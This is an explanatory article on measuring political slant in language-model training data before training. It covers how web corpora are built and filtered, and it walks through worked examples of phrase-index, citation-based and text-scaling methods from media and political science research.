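# Measuring political slant in language-model training text before training begins

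## What slant means and what a training corpus contains

Political slant is the degree to which a text's wording, positions or choice of subjects resembles that of one political side rather than another. Economists and political scientists have measured it in newspapers and speeches for about two decades. It now also matters in the text used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because the political opinions in a model's output may come partly from that text. A developer can examine the text before paying for training.

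A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The pretraining corpus is the text used in the first and longest stage of training. It consists of documents, each usually the text of one web page but sometimes a book, a scientific paper or a file of code.

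*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training sequence for a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI released in full. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage called midtraining added 100 billion tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage added long documents. These three stages produce a base model, which continues any text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example dialogues, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good ones. Building the base model takes over 90% of the computing, which is why it helps to know about slant before training starts.

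### How a corpus is assembled

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers without their own crawler mostly get it from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that archives web pages. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The archive is a sample of the web, and the organisation's director and main engineer both reject the idea that it is a copy of the internet, in interviews for Baack (2024), *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The crawler ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when more domains link to a site, directly or through short chains of links. It is more likely to visit high-scoring domains and fetches more of their pages. Most of the content is English, and some large publishers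 block the crawler. The archive therefore favours well-linked English sites before any model developer processes it.

A web page's code includes menus, advertisements and cookie notices, so an extraction program has to find the main text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found too much menu text in Common Crawl's own plain-text files, and a model trained on more careful extractions did better. Leftover menu text affects the measurement of slant slightly, because it counts as part of a page's wording. A language filter comes next. FineWeb's filter kept pages that a classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English. *Ai2 Dolma* (Soldaini, 2023) reports a looser threshold of 0.5 for the first version of the Dolma corpus, because language detectors tend to do worse on English dialects of minority groups.

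Very little survives all this. For the RefinedWeb corpus, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, had 48% of the original documents left after the language filter, 23% after rules against spam and garbled text, and roughly a tenth after removing duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues give document counts for the web part of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3:

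| Step in Dolma 3 | Documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| Rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing passages repeated across pages | 9.7 billion |

Deduplication changes what a count of documents means. A news agency story on 300 newspaper sites counts as 300 documents before this step and may count as one afterwards. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots, then found that in a crawl from 2013 the tenth they had kept was worse text than the nine tenths they had removed. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, and further filters reduced the final corpus to 15 trillion. A page that stayed online for years can therefore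 occur many times in FineWeb but only once in Dolma 3, at least before mixing.

Quality filtering introduces judgments about what text is worth having. C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus" that *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced, used fixed rules, one of which dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4 has 156 billion tokens with this rule and would have 198 billion without it. The list was aimed at pornography and removed about a fifth of the tokens, including, Baack notes, harmless text from LGBTQ communities.

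Newer pipelines also use classifiers that score how closely a page resembles an approved sample. For Dolma 3, the sample included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a forum. Soldaini remarks in a footnote that quality filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological", and there is some evidence that they at least change how much of the text covers political subjects. The *FineWeb Datasheet* compares FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier picked for educational value, with no filter for politics. In FineWeb-Edu, the share of "History, Culture, Politics" was 2.2 percentage points higher and that of "Energy, Environment, Climate" 1.2 points higher, while "Business, Finance, Law" was 3.2 points lower and "Crime, Law, Police" 1.2 points lower.

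The last step is mixing, which means deciding how much of each kind of text goes into training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics, one of them "Politics", and each topic into 20 quality tiers. They then trained many very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of benchmark tasks. The winning mixture had far more science and software than the web does. Within each topic, they dropped the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Their pool of about 9 trillion tokens from all sources became a mix of 5.9 trillion, so a slant figure for the pool may not hold for the mix the model learns from.

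### Politics, leaning, stance and accuracy

People discussing political "bias" in text tend to conflate four properties. One is whether a document is about politics. An encyclopedia entry on how a parliament passes a budget is about politics but takes no side.

Leaning is a label of left, right or neutral for a document or a source. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had language models assign these labels to samples from several corpora. The instructions named three cues: partisan vocabulary ("death tax" versus "estate tax"), agreement with a party's positions, and which aspects of an issue the document covers or omits. The "neutral" label applies to recipes, the budget entry and centrist opinion. Politically engaged documents are those labelled left or right, and there are fewer of them than documents about politics.

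Stance is narrower and means support for or opposition to one named policy. Ceron and colleagues scored it separately for eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. A single stance is easy to translate into a leaning. Support for tighter migration limits, for example, counts as right. But a document can express support for both open borders and deep budget cuts, which point in opposite directions. When the researchers turned stances into leanings to test their classifier, they kept only documents whose stances all pointed the same way, which left 145 of 200.

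Slant also differs from factual accuracy. An article about wrongful arrests and one about crimes by people on parole can both be entirely true, yet most readers would place them on different political sides. A false report of a celebrity's death has no political leaning. Ceron and colleagues leave the relation between political stance and factuality to future work, and a slant score alone doesn't measure factual accuracy.

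### Relative and absolute slant

Two corpora can be compared on a common left-right scale without defining a neutral point, but calling a corpus left of neutral requires choosing one. It could be the midpoint between two parties' politicians, the average opinion of a country's voters, or an equal number of left and right documents. These points can differ. For example, a corpus with equal numbers of left and right documents would be well to the left of a conservative electorate.

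These choices often appear only in the details of a method. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles that people had scored from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and they counted scores from 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral. A narrower band would relabel some neutral articles as left or right, not necessarily in equal numbers. Their instructions tie "left" to Democratic and progressive views and "right" to Republican and conservative ones, so their neutral point lies somewhere between two American parties. But the statements they used to test models' political positions come from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Much of the literature reports a left-to-right ratio, the number of documents labelled left divided by the number labelled right. Treating a ratio of 1 as neutral is an extra assumption.

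### What newspapers and speeches have that web text lacks

Researchers developed the older methods of measuring slant on text that is convenient to study, such as newspapers and legislative speeches. A newspaper has a known publisher. A legislative speech has a known speaker with a party label, so the speeches provide examples of left-wing and right-wing language. Each collection is mostly political, or a researcher can easily pick out the part that is, and it belongs to one genre and a known period.

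The *FineWeb Datasheet* describes a web corpus in which each record holds the text, its web address, the crawl date, a language score, a token count and some file identifiers, but no author, party or publication date. The sample record, a 69-token description of a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée, comes from an October 2021 crawl, but the recipe could be years older. Publication dates are generally hard to recover. *CORTEX* (2026), which covers a newer web corpus, reports that Resiliparse, the extraction program used for Dolma 3, does not find them reliably. FineWeb's crawls run from 2013 to 2024, long enough for a phrase associated with one political side to become associated with the other.

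A document's web address sometimes identifies its publisher, but The Pile, an older and widely used corpus, has no addresses. Deduplication also makes addresses less reliable as a guide to the publisher. When several sites carry near-copies of an article, the Dolma 3 pipeline keeps the copy the crawler fetched last, which may come from a site that merely reposted it. Genre varies from page to page, and political text makes up only a few percent of the documents in the corpora that researchers have examined.

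### Scoring a rater, and comparing two sets of scores

A person, a trained classifier or a language model with instructions assigns the labels. Precision, recall and F1 describe the mistakes this rater makes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are truly left-leaning, and that a rater labels 80 documents left, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of its "left" labels that are right, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the truly left-leaning documents that it found, 60/100 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67, and is low whenever either is low.

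Precision depends on how common the labelled category is. The rater in the example wrongly labelled 20 of the 900 other documents. If it made errors at the same rates on text where only 10 documents in 1,000 are left-leaning, it would find 6 of them and wrongly label 22 others as left-leaning. Precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.21, while recall would stay at 0.60. A precision figure from a set of political news articles therefore does not apply to web text, where left and right documents are rare.

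Unequal recall distorts a left-to-right ratio. On news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier found 59% of the left documents and 75% of the right ones. Ignoring false positives, it would count 59 left and 75 right documents in a corpus with 100 of each, a ratio of 0.79, and the corpus would look right-leaning. Comparisons between corpora are more reliable if the classifier errs at the same rates on both. Two corpora with true ratios of 2 and 3 would then have measured ratios of about 1.6 and 2.4, which are too low but in the correct order.

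Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is a fraction. The numerator is the sum, over all pairs, of the first number's distance from its list's average times the second number's distance from its own. The denominator is the square root of (the sum of squared distances in the first list × the sum of squared distances in the second). The result lies between −1 and 1. If a corpus scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for support of four policies, and a model trained on it scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the products sum to 0.14, the squared distances sum to 0.20 and 0.14, and *r* = 0.14 / √(0.20 × 0.14) ≈ 0.84. Adding 0.3 to every one of the model's scores leaves *r* unchanged. A high correlation therefore shows that the corpus and the model favour the same policies over others, but the model may still support all of them far more than the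 corpus does.

### What measurement before training could be for

Documentation is the least demanding use of a slant measure. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* argues that whoever releases a web corpus should describe its contents, including what the filters removed. Ceron and colleagues want the political composition of training data recorded so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to it. A relative measure is enough for this if its error rates are known and everyone applies it the same way.

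A developer who wants to add or remove text on political grounds also needs an absolute reference point to use as a target, and accurate labels for the particular documents being added or removed. Topic confounding, which means mistaking a difference in subject for a difference in views, becomes a serious problem here. If a rater labels pages on gay rights as left because of their subject, removing some of the "left" pages reduces coverage of the subject along with any opinions about it.

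To predict behaviour, a measure must also track something in the finished model, which even perfect labels would not guarantee. A base model learns to continue a left-wing article in a left-wing way and a right-wing one in a right-wing way, so its answer to a question may not reflect the average slant of its corpus. Post-training can change its answers further. Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations do not establish that altering the data would shift the model in proportion.

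## Newspapers scored by the phrases politicians use

A phrase index measures a text's slant by how often it uses phrases that one party's politicians use more than the other's. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) built the best-known one in *What Drives Media Slant?* and scored the 2005 news coverage of 433 American daily newspapers, which had about 74% of the country's daily circulation. Their leading example is the federal tax on the property of people who have died. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". The ratio was 1.3 at the *Washington Times*, which has a more conservative reputation.

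### Choosing the phrases

The phrases came from the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. A script matched each passage to its speaker and removed procedural speech, block quotations and documents that members had inserted. It then deleted very common words and cut the rest to their roots, so "war on terror" and "wars against terror" both became "war terror". Finally, it counted how often each speaker used every two-word and three-word phrase. In a longer draft with the same title, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) explain that most single words occur in too many contexts to be informative, and that phrases of four or more words added little precision.

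This produced millions of phrases, many of them useless for scoring a newspaper. The economists kept two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines between 2000 and 2005, and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000. They also dropped any phrase found in more than 400,000 articles. These rules exclude procedural phrases such as "yield the remainder of my time" and everyday phrases such as "exchange rate". The economists acknowledge that the cut-offs are arbitrary, but tighter ones gave similar results.

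They ranked the remaining phrases by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which measures how unevenly the two parties use a phrase:

χ² = (R × d − D × r)² / [(R + D) × (R + r) × (D + d) × (r + d)]

R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and r and d are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The textbook version also multiplies by the total number of phrases, but that total is the same for every phrase of a given length, so it doesn't change the ranking.

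Suppose each party spoke a million two-word phrases. In the textbook version of the score, "death tax" would score about 272 and "estate tax" about 92. A phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat said would score 1. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would put that phrase at the top of the list, although a single use could easily be chance. Gentzkow and Shapiro took the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length, 1,000 in all.

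Some of these phrases are competing names for the same thing. Republicans used "personal accounts" more and Democrats used "private accounts" more for a plan to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions. Republicans also used "tax relief" more, while Democrats used "tax breaks" more. Many other phrases on the list reflect subjects that one party talked about more, such as "minimum wage", "credit card" and "Rosa Parks" for Democrats, and "stem cell", "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" for Republicans.

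### From phrase counts to a score

The next step needs a number for each politician's ideology. Gentzkow and Shapiro used George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the 2004 presidential election in the member's district or state. Call this share y. For each phrase p, they computed its share f of a member's uses of all 1,000 phrases, and fitted a straight line across the members of Congress:

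f = a + b × y + error

The intercept a is the share the line predicts where Bush got no votes, and the slope b is how much the predicted share rises as Bush's vote goes from 0 to 100%. A phrase that members from Republican areas favour has a positive b.

A newspaper has phrase shares but no y, so the formula finds the value of y that brings the lines' predictions closest to the paper's actual shares, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences:

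score = Σ b × (f − a) / Σ b²

Both sums run over all the phrases. The table shows the calculation for an invented newspaper, using only three phrases and invented intercepts and slopes.

| Phrase | a | b | Uses in paper | f | f − a | b × (f − a) | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | 0.10 | 0.40 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.16 |
| estate tax | 0.50 | −0.30 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
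| minimum wage | 0.40 | −0.10 | 38 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | | 100 | | | 0.080 | 0.26 |

The newspaper's score is 0.080 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31. It chooses among these phrases roughly like a member of Congress whose district gave Bush 31% of the vote.

Suppose the newspaper runs a series on the minimum wage and uses that phrase another 100 times. The three shares become 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69, and the score falls to 0.25. The score has moved left even though the newspaper's wording and views haven't changed, which is a case of topic confounding. This also happened in the real data. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often used the phrase "African American", which Democrats in Congress used far more than Republicans did. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the newspaper. They later worked with Matt Taddy on a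 model of congressional speech, published in 2019, that handles subject matter more carefully.

### How well the index holds up

Some of the phrases have a documented partisan history. In a 2005 memo, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". The chi-squared ranking automatically placed the two phrases on opposite partisan sides.

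The formula can also score members of Congress, whose y is known. Their scores correlate with their true y at 0.61. Squaring that gives 0.37, so ideology accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores and the other 63% is noise. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest assuming the same share of noise among newspapers, which is probably a little generous to the index because the phrases and slopes came from the same members' speeches.

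For newspapers there is no true y to check against. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared their scores with ratings, on a scale from liberal to conservative, that readers had submitted to the media directory Mondo Times. The correlation was 0.40 among papers with at least two ratings and at least 25,000 uses of the phrases. In the draft, they report only 0.24 for all 103 papers with more than one rating. Neither correlation is high, but the ratings are also poor, because most papers had only a few and readers were judging the opinion pages along with the news. Newspaper sales give some independent support for the scores. Within a single metropolitan area, papers scored further right sell relatively better in postal districts where a larger share of political donations goes to Republicans.

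The index is meant to measure news, so the searches excluded Associated Press stories and articles with words such as "editorial", "op-ed" or "letter" in the headline or author field. Gentzkow and Shapiro then checked the remaining articles containing seven of the phrases, judging each from its headline and first paragraph. About 71% were the paper's own news stories, 22% were clearly or possibly opinion, and letters and wire stories made up 3% each. The opinion share was 51% for "death tax". In a separate check on full articles, 10% of the uses were inside quotation marks, compared with 36% for "death tax". Quoting local members of Congress could automatically make papers resemble their representatives, but these direct quotations were only 0.3% of uses in ten randomly chosen papers.

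The average newspaper scored 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Gentzkow and Shapiro's index compares newspapers with one another and contains no standard of true or unbiased reporting, so they reject the interpretation that 0.47, which is below an even split, shows a small bias to the left. In the draft, they add that the idea of a paper having "less slant" has no meaning in their framework. They did compare the average with the slant that would earn the newspapers the most money given their readers' politics, which they estimated at 0.46. The average paper was very slightly to the right of that.

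### Scoring by think-tank citations

*A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) scored 20 American news outlets by which think tanks and policy groups their news stories cited, and concluded that the media had a strong liberal bias. Research assistants searched for 200 groups in the outlets and in the Congressional Record for 1993 to 2002. Each member of Congress had a score based on how Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation, rated their votes, with higher scores for more liberal members. The assistants left out citations that only criticised a group or that gave it a political label ("even the conservative Heritage Foundation"), so that they counted only cases where the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert.

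In their model, the probability that a member with score x cites group j, out of all the groups k, is

exp(a_j + b_j × x) / Σ exp(a_k + b_k × x)

where a_j captures how often everyone cites the group and b_j how much its appeal grows as the member's score rises. The same formula applies to a news outlet, with an unknown score c in place of x. A computer then searches for the values of all the a's, b's and c's that make the recorded citations most probable.

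In an example with only two groups, the conservative group has a = 0 and b = 0, and the liberal group has a = −2 and b = 0.04. A member who scores 50 then cites both groups equally often. If an outlet cites the liberal group twice as often as the conservative one, exp(−2 + 0.04 × c) = 2, so the outlet's score c is about 67.

Groseclose and Milyo put the centrist American voter at 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets scored to the left of that, all but the *Washington Times* and Fox News' *Special Report*. The *New York Times* resembled the speeches of Joe Lieberman, then a Democratic senator, and the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal* had the most liberal score. By "bias" they meant a preference in what to report, not dishonesty or inaccuracy, and they suggested that readers who disliked the word could substitute "slant".

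*Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* (Nyhan, 2012) makes the most damaging criticism, which is that the model assumes reporters and politicians use the same process to choose which think tanks and other groups to cite. Reporters may want technical experts more than politicians do, and more of the recognised experts may work at left-of-centre groups. The Heritage Foundation puts great effort into influencing legislators, and if that makes members of Congress cite it more than reporters do, the model makes the reporters look liberal. The data also come from different periods. For several newspapers, they covered less than a year in 2001 and 2002, mostly after the September 11 attacks. A story from that time might quote a Bush administration official and then Amnesty International for balance, and the model would count only Amnesty. Nyhan also cites John Gasper's finding that the outlets'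 scores were not stable over time.

An odd result in Groseclose and Milyo's data supports this criticism. The American Civil Liberties Union scored 49.8, almost exactly at the centre, because it opposed a campaign finance bill that Republicans also opposed. The Republican senator Mitch McConnell made more than an eighth of the citations of the group in Congress. Without his citations, the group's score rises to 55.9.

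Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated the point about expertise and replied that the error could run in either direction. If journalists care more about quality than legislators do and the liberal groups are the better ones, the media look too liberal. The same happens if neither is true. If only one is true, the media look too conservative. They also controlled for three measures of a group's scholarly character, and the average outlet's score moved by less than three points. But the measures included closed membership and staff titles such as "fellow", and Nyhan objects that these put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative lobby, in the same category as the RAND Corporation. The small shift after controlling for such measures is therefore weak evidence that expertise doesn't bias the scores.

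Groseclose later argued that such worries don't matter in practice because his scores agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's. Only six newspapers have both scores, and Nyhan calculates a correlation of 0.36 across them. It rises to 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal* and falls to −0.90 without the *Washington Times*. The *Journal* is the second furthest right of the six on the phrase index but the furthest left by the citation method. Groseclose suspects that Gentzkow and Shapiro's searches picked up the *Journal*'s conservative opinion pieces, which is possible given what their own check found. Still, the correlation can't validate either method, because removing one newspaper can change its sign.

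In *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011) object that Groseclose's method treats the range of politicians and advocacy groups as representative. Advocacy groups exist because somebody funded them, and a politician slightly left of centre might cite a centrist group only because nothing closer exists. They also complain that Groseclose moves between two meanings of media bias, inaccurate reporting and a mismatch with the audience's opinions. Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index also uses Congress as a yardstick, but the first objection applies less to it because they use it only to compare newspapers. Nyhan recommends the index as the better starting point.

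### Applying the index to web text

Anyone can try the phrase index on a web corpus, but its assumptions make it difficult to apply there. *Political Slant of United States Daily Newspapers, 2005* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2009) contains the phrase list and the counts for every newspaper and member of Congress, and counting phrases takes little compute even in trillions of tokens.

A newspaper's score is based on a whole year of articles. In 2005, the average paper used the 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times, and papers in the bottom quarter by circulation averaged over 4,000 uses. A single web page may contain only one. With the three-phrase list above, a page that contains "death tax" once and neither of the other phrases has shares of 1, 0 and 0 and a score of 2.12, which corresponds to a district that gave Bush 212% of its vote. A page with only a single "estate tax" scores −0.58. Scores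 like these can't classify individual documents as left or right. Combining pages by website helps for large publishers, but Common Crawl's August 2026 archive averages only about 65 pages per domain before any filtering.

Pooling an entire corpus gives more than enough phrase uses, but most of them may have nothing to do with politics. "Credit card" was one of the ten most Democratic two-word phrases in Congress, but on the web it also appears on online checkout pages. Estate lawyers write "estate tax" because that is the tax's name. "Cell lines" and "stem cell" were Republican phrases in 2005 because of a fight over embryo research, but biology papers use them as ordinary scientific terms. The final Dolma 3 mixture contains far more science than the web does, so a phrase index might place it to the right of the unmixed web for that reason alone. A researcher could score only the political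 documents, but selecting them takes a classifier, which would also make mistakes.

Quotations were a modest problem in news stories, where they made up 10% of the phrases' uses. The problem is probably worse on the web, where forum posts, fact-checks and blogs often repeat an opponent's phrase to attack it. A page that reprints Luntz's memo contains both "private accounts" and "personal accounts", so a Republican strategy document adds to the Democratic count. Groseclose and Milyo had people read each citation and discard the hostile ones, which isn't feasible for billions of pages.

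Lists of partisan phrases also go out of date. The 2005 list includes "oil for food scandal", "Saddam Hussein" and the name of a judge whose nomination the Senate was debating. The list also depends on who held power. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and "minority leader" was a Republican phrase while "cut funding" was a Democratic one. Both phrases could easily switch sides after an election. When Gentzkow and Shapiro scored newspapers for earlier years, they chose a new set of 1,000 phrases from each year's Congressional Record, according to a footnote in the 2006 draft. Web records generally lack a publication date, so researchers usually can't match a page to the right year's list.

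A phrase can also lose its slant while staying in use. In 2011 Gross and colleagues listed "Affordable Care Act" among "political sales terms" and gave "the Obama health care plan" as the more descriptive alternative. Most people now use "Affordable Care Act" as the law's ordinary name.

Text from outside the United States causes a different kind of error. Britain's equivalent of the estate tax is called inheritance tax, so a British columnist can demand its abolition without writing "estate tax" or "death tax". The column may still get a score because it contains "natural gas" or "minimum wage", but that score would measure its resemblance to American politicians on a subject it barely mentions. Text in other languages gets no score.

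Finally, many documents contain none of the 1,000 phrases, so every share is zero divided by zero and the formula gives no score. This doesn't matter for a recipe, but a personal essay on why abortion is wrong, or why the rich should pay more tax, can express a strong political view in ordinary words that no one in Congress uses as a slogan. The index misses such documents, and it may miss more of them on one side than on the other. This was mostly not a problem for newspapers, which pick up the vocabulary of Congress by covering it and local versions of national disputes. Other researchers have measured how much less accurate slant raters become on new kinds of text.

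### Congressional phrases in text written by AI systems

So far, the closest application of the index to language models has been to score the text they write. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, updated the phrase list and used it to score text from 20 chatbots, 6 base models, and LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two models given extra training on politically slanted text.

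Rozado took only two-word phrases from the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022. He kept those that were reasonably common in a sample of *New York Times* articles, removed the 100 most common, and selected the 1,000 with the highest chi-squared values for each party. Typical phrases were "affordable care", "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats, and "balanced budget", "southern border" and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. Each model then wrote 30 texts of policy advice on each of 27 topics and 15 texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists, for a total of 5,160 texts per model. The texts are all about politics and Rozado pooled them, which avoids two of the problems with web pages.

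In place of Gentzkow and Shapiro's regressions, he measured how far a model's phrase shares were from each party's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two lists of shares p and q, with m the average of p and q for each phrase, it is

½ Σ p × log(p/m) + ½ Σ q × log(q/m)

The divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and largest when they share no phrases. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'.

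All 20 chatbots had negative scores. The base models did too, but their scores were much closer to zero. LeftwingGPT used many more Democratic phrases, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

To check the method, Rozado scored a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the outlets' ratings from AllSides, a company that rates media on a five-point scale from left to right. This is twice the correlation that Gentzkow and Shapiro found with reader ratings, perhaps partly because Rozado's outlets ranged from clearly left to clearly right, while most local newspapers are near the middle. The result is good evidence that the method can rank news outlets. But adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the correlation, so it doesn't show that a score of zero is politically neutral.

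Rozado offers two possible explanations for RightwingGPT's weak result. Its training may have been less thorough, or Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". In the second case, any ordinary text would look somewhat Democratic. Subject matter could have a similar effect, since a factual biography of Barack Obama is likely to mention the Affordable Care Act. Rozado also notes that he worked from a mostly American standpoint.

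The gap between chatbots and base models is harder to explain this way, because both produced English text on the same subjects. But base models often fail to follow instructions and their output is often incoherent, and Rozado warns that this noise may make their slant look smaller than it is.

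## Models of speech that separate subject from viewpoint

A newspaper that runs a series on the minimum wage moves left on the phrase index, regardless of the series' viewpoint. Political scientists encountered the same problem, topic confounding, when they began using computers to place manifestos and speeches on a left-right scale. They developed several later methods to solve it.

### Wordscores and Wordfish

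Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) introduced a method called Wordscores in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*. It starts from reference texts, whose positions the researcher knows or is willing to assume. To score the British parties' 1997 manifestos, they used the 1992 manifestos of the same three parties as reference texts and took the parties' positions from surveys of experts. Each word w then gets a score S:

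P_wr = F_wr / Σ F_wr

S_w = Σ P_wr × A_r

F_wr is the word's share of all the words in reference text r, and both sums run over the reference texts. P_wr is the probability that someone who sees the word is reading text r rather than another reference text. A_r is the position of text r. In the paper's example, "choice" occurs 10 times per 10,000 words in text A (position −1) and 30 times per 10,000 in text B (position +1). The probabilities are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so the word scores 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. A new text's score is the average score of its words, with each word counted as often as it occurs.

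These formulas treat differences in subject and differences in opinion the same way. Suppose the left party's manifesto has a long chapter on hospitals, so that "hospital" occurs 30 times per 10,000 words there and 10 times per 10,000 in the right party's. The word scores −0.5. A speech in favour of selling public hospitals will use the word often, and each use moves the speech's score to the left. Wordscores gives a standard error, which is smaller when a text's words have similar scores. A speech that keeps repeating "hospital" could therefore get a wrong score with a small standard error.

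Laver and colleagues warn that the reference texts must come from the same context as the texts to be scored. Manifestos, for example, are a poor choice for scoring legislative speeches because speeches have a different vocabulary. Their method of rescaling causes another problem for mixed text. Most words are common to all the reference texts and score near the middle, so the raw scores of new texts bunch together. The researchers therefore stretch these scores until they vary as much as the positions of the reference texts. Rescaling a set of recipes this way would spread their scores as widely as the positions of the party manifestos.

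Wordfish needs no reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008) presented it in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts* and used it on German parties from 1990 to 2005. It treats the number of times word j occurs in document i as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that happen at some average rate. *Wordkrill* (2025), which extends the method to several dimensions, gives the average rate λ as

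log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j × θ_i

Here α_i is higher for longer documents and ψ_j is higher for more common words. θ_i is the document's position, and β_j measures how strongly the word's use depends on it. If "debt" has β = 0.8, a document at θ = 1 uses the word exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2 times as often as an equally long document at θ = 0. All four sets of numbers are estimated together from the word counts.

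The estimated positions lie along whichever single dimension best explains the differences in word use. This will be a left-right dimension if the texts discuss the same things and differ mainly in ideology. In a follow-up, *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts* (2009), the same two researchers extended the German series back to 1969 and found that "agenda effects dominate" if they used the whole manifestos, meaning that changes in what the parties discussed outweighed the differences in their views. *Fightin' Words*, a paper on finding the words that distinguish two groups, points out odd results from these methods. "Motorway" was a Labour word in the Wordscores paper, and "pornographie" was the word that best defined the German left in the Wordfish paper, although both words name a subject without expressing an opinion about it.

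### Comparing speakers within a debate

Lauderdale and Herzog (2016), in *Measuring political positions from legislative speech*, show how this happens in a single debate. On 23 December 2009, the US Senate held its last debate before a party-line vote to move forward with the Affordable Care Act. Wordfish put most Democrats at one end of its scale and most Republicans at the other, but it put two Democrats who supported the bill, Conrad and Baucus, at the far right. Conrad had begun by announcing that he would talk about the limit on government debt, which he wanted to raise, instead of health care. Republicans were using "debt" and "deficit" to attack the bill, so these words had a high β. "Obama" also had a high β, and Conrad used the name while defending the president.

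Their solution, Wordshoal, has two steps. It first runs Wordfish separately on each debate, so that it compares speakers only with others who were discussing the same business. It then looks for one overall position per speaker that best explains the speaker's positions in all the debates:

position in debate ≈ a + b × overall position

Each debate has its own a and b. If a debate divides speakers along the usual lines, b is far from zero. When they differ for some unrelated reason, b is near zero and the debate hardly affects the result. A speech like Conrad's still gets a bad score in its own debate, but that is only one of the speaker's many scores.

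Wordshoal did much better than Wordfish on speeches from the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament. For 10,073 speeches from 2002 to 2007, the correlation between a member's score and membership of the governing coalition was 0.15 with Wordfish and 0.89 with Wordshoal. Lauderdale and Herzog conclude that the older methods do poorly except on narrowly selected texts that discuss the same issues in the same style. However, the main division they found in the Dáil was between government and opposition, which isn't the same as left and right. Holding the subject constant removes one source of error, but researchers still have to interpret the remaining differences.

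### Text-based ideal points

Most text doesn't come sorted into debates. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, deal with this by estimating the topics and the authors' positions together. An ideal point is a politician's position on a political scale, which researchers usually estimate from votes. In this model, the number of times that word v occurs in document d is

y_dv ~ Pois( Σ_k θ_dk × β_kv × exp(x_a × η_kv) )

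"Pois" means a draw from a Poisson distribution whose average is in the brackets, and the sum runs over all topics k. θ_dk is how much document d discusses topic k, whereas Wordfish uses θ for the position. β_kv is how often a neutral author uses word v when discussing that topic. x_a is the ideal point of the document's author, and η_kv is how much the word's use in that topic depends on the ideal point. The exponential keeps the rate positive and equals 1 for an author at zero or a word with η = 0.

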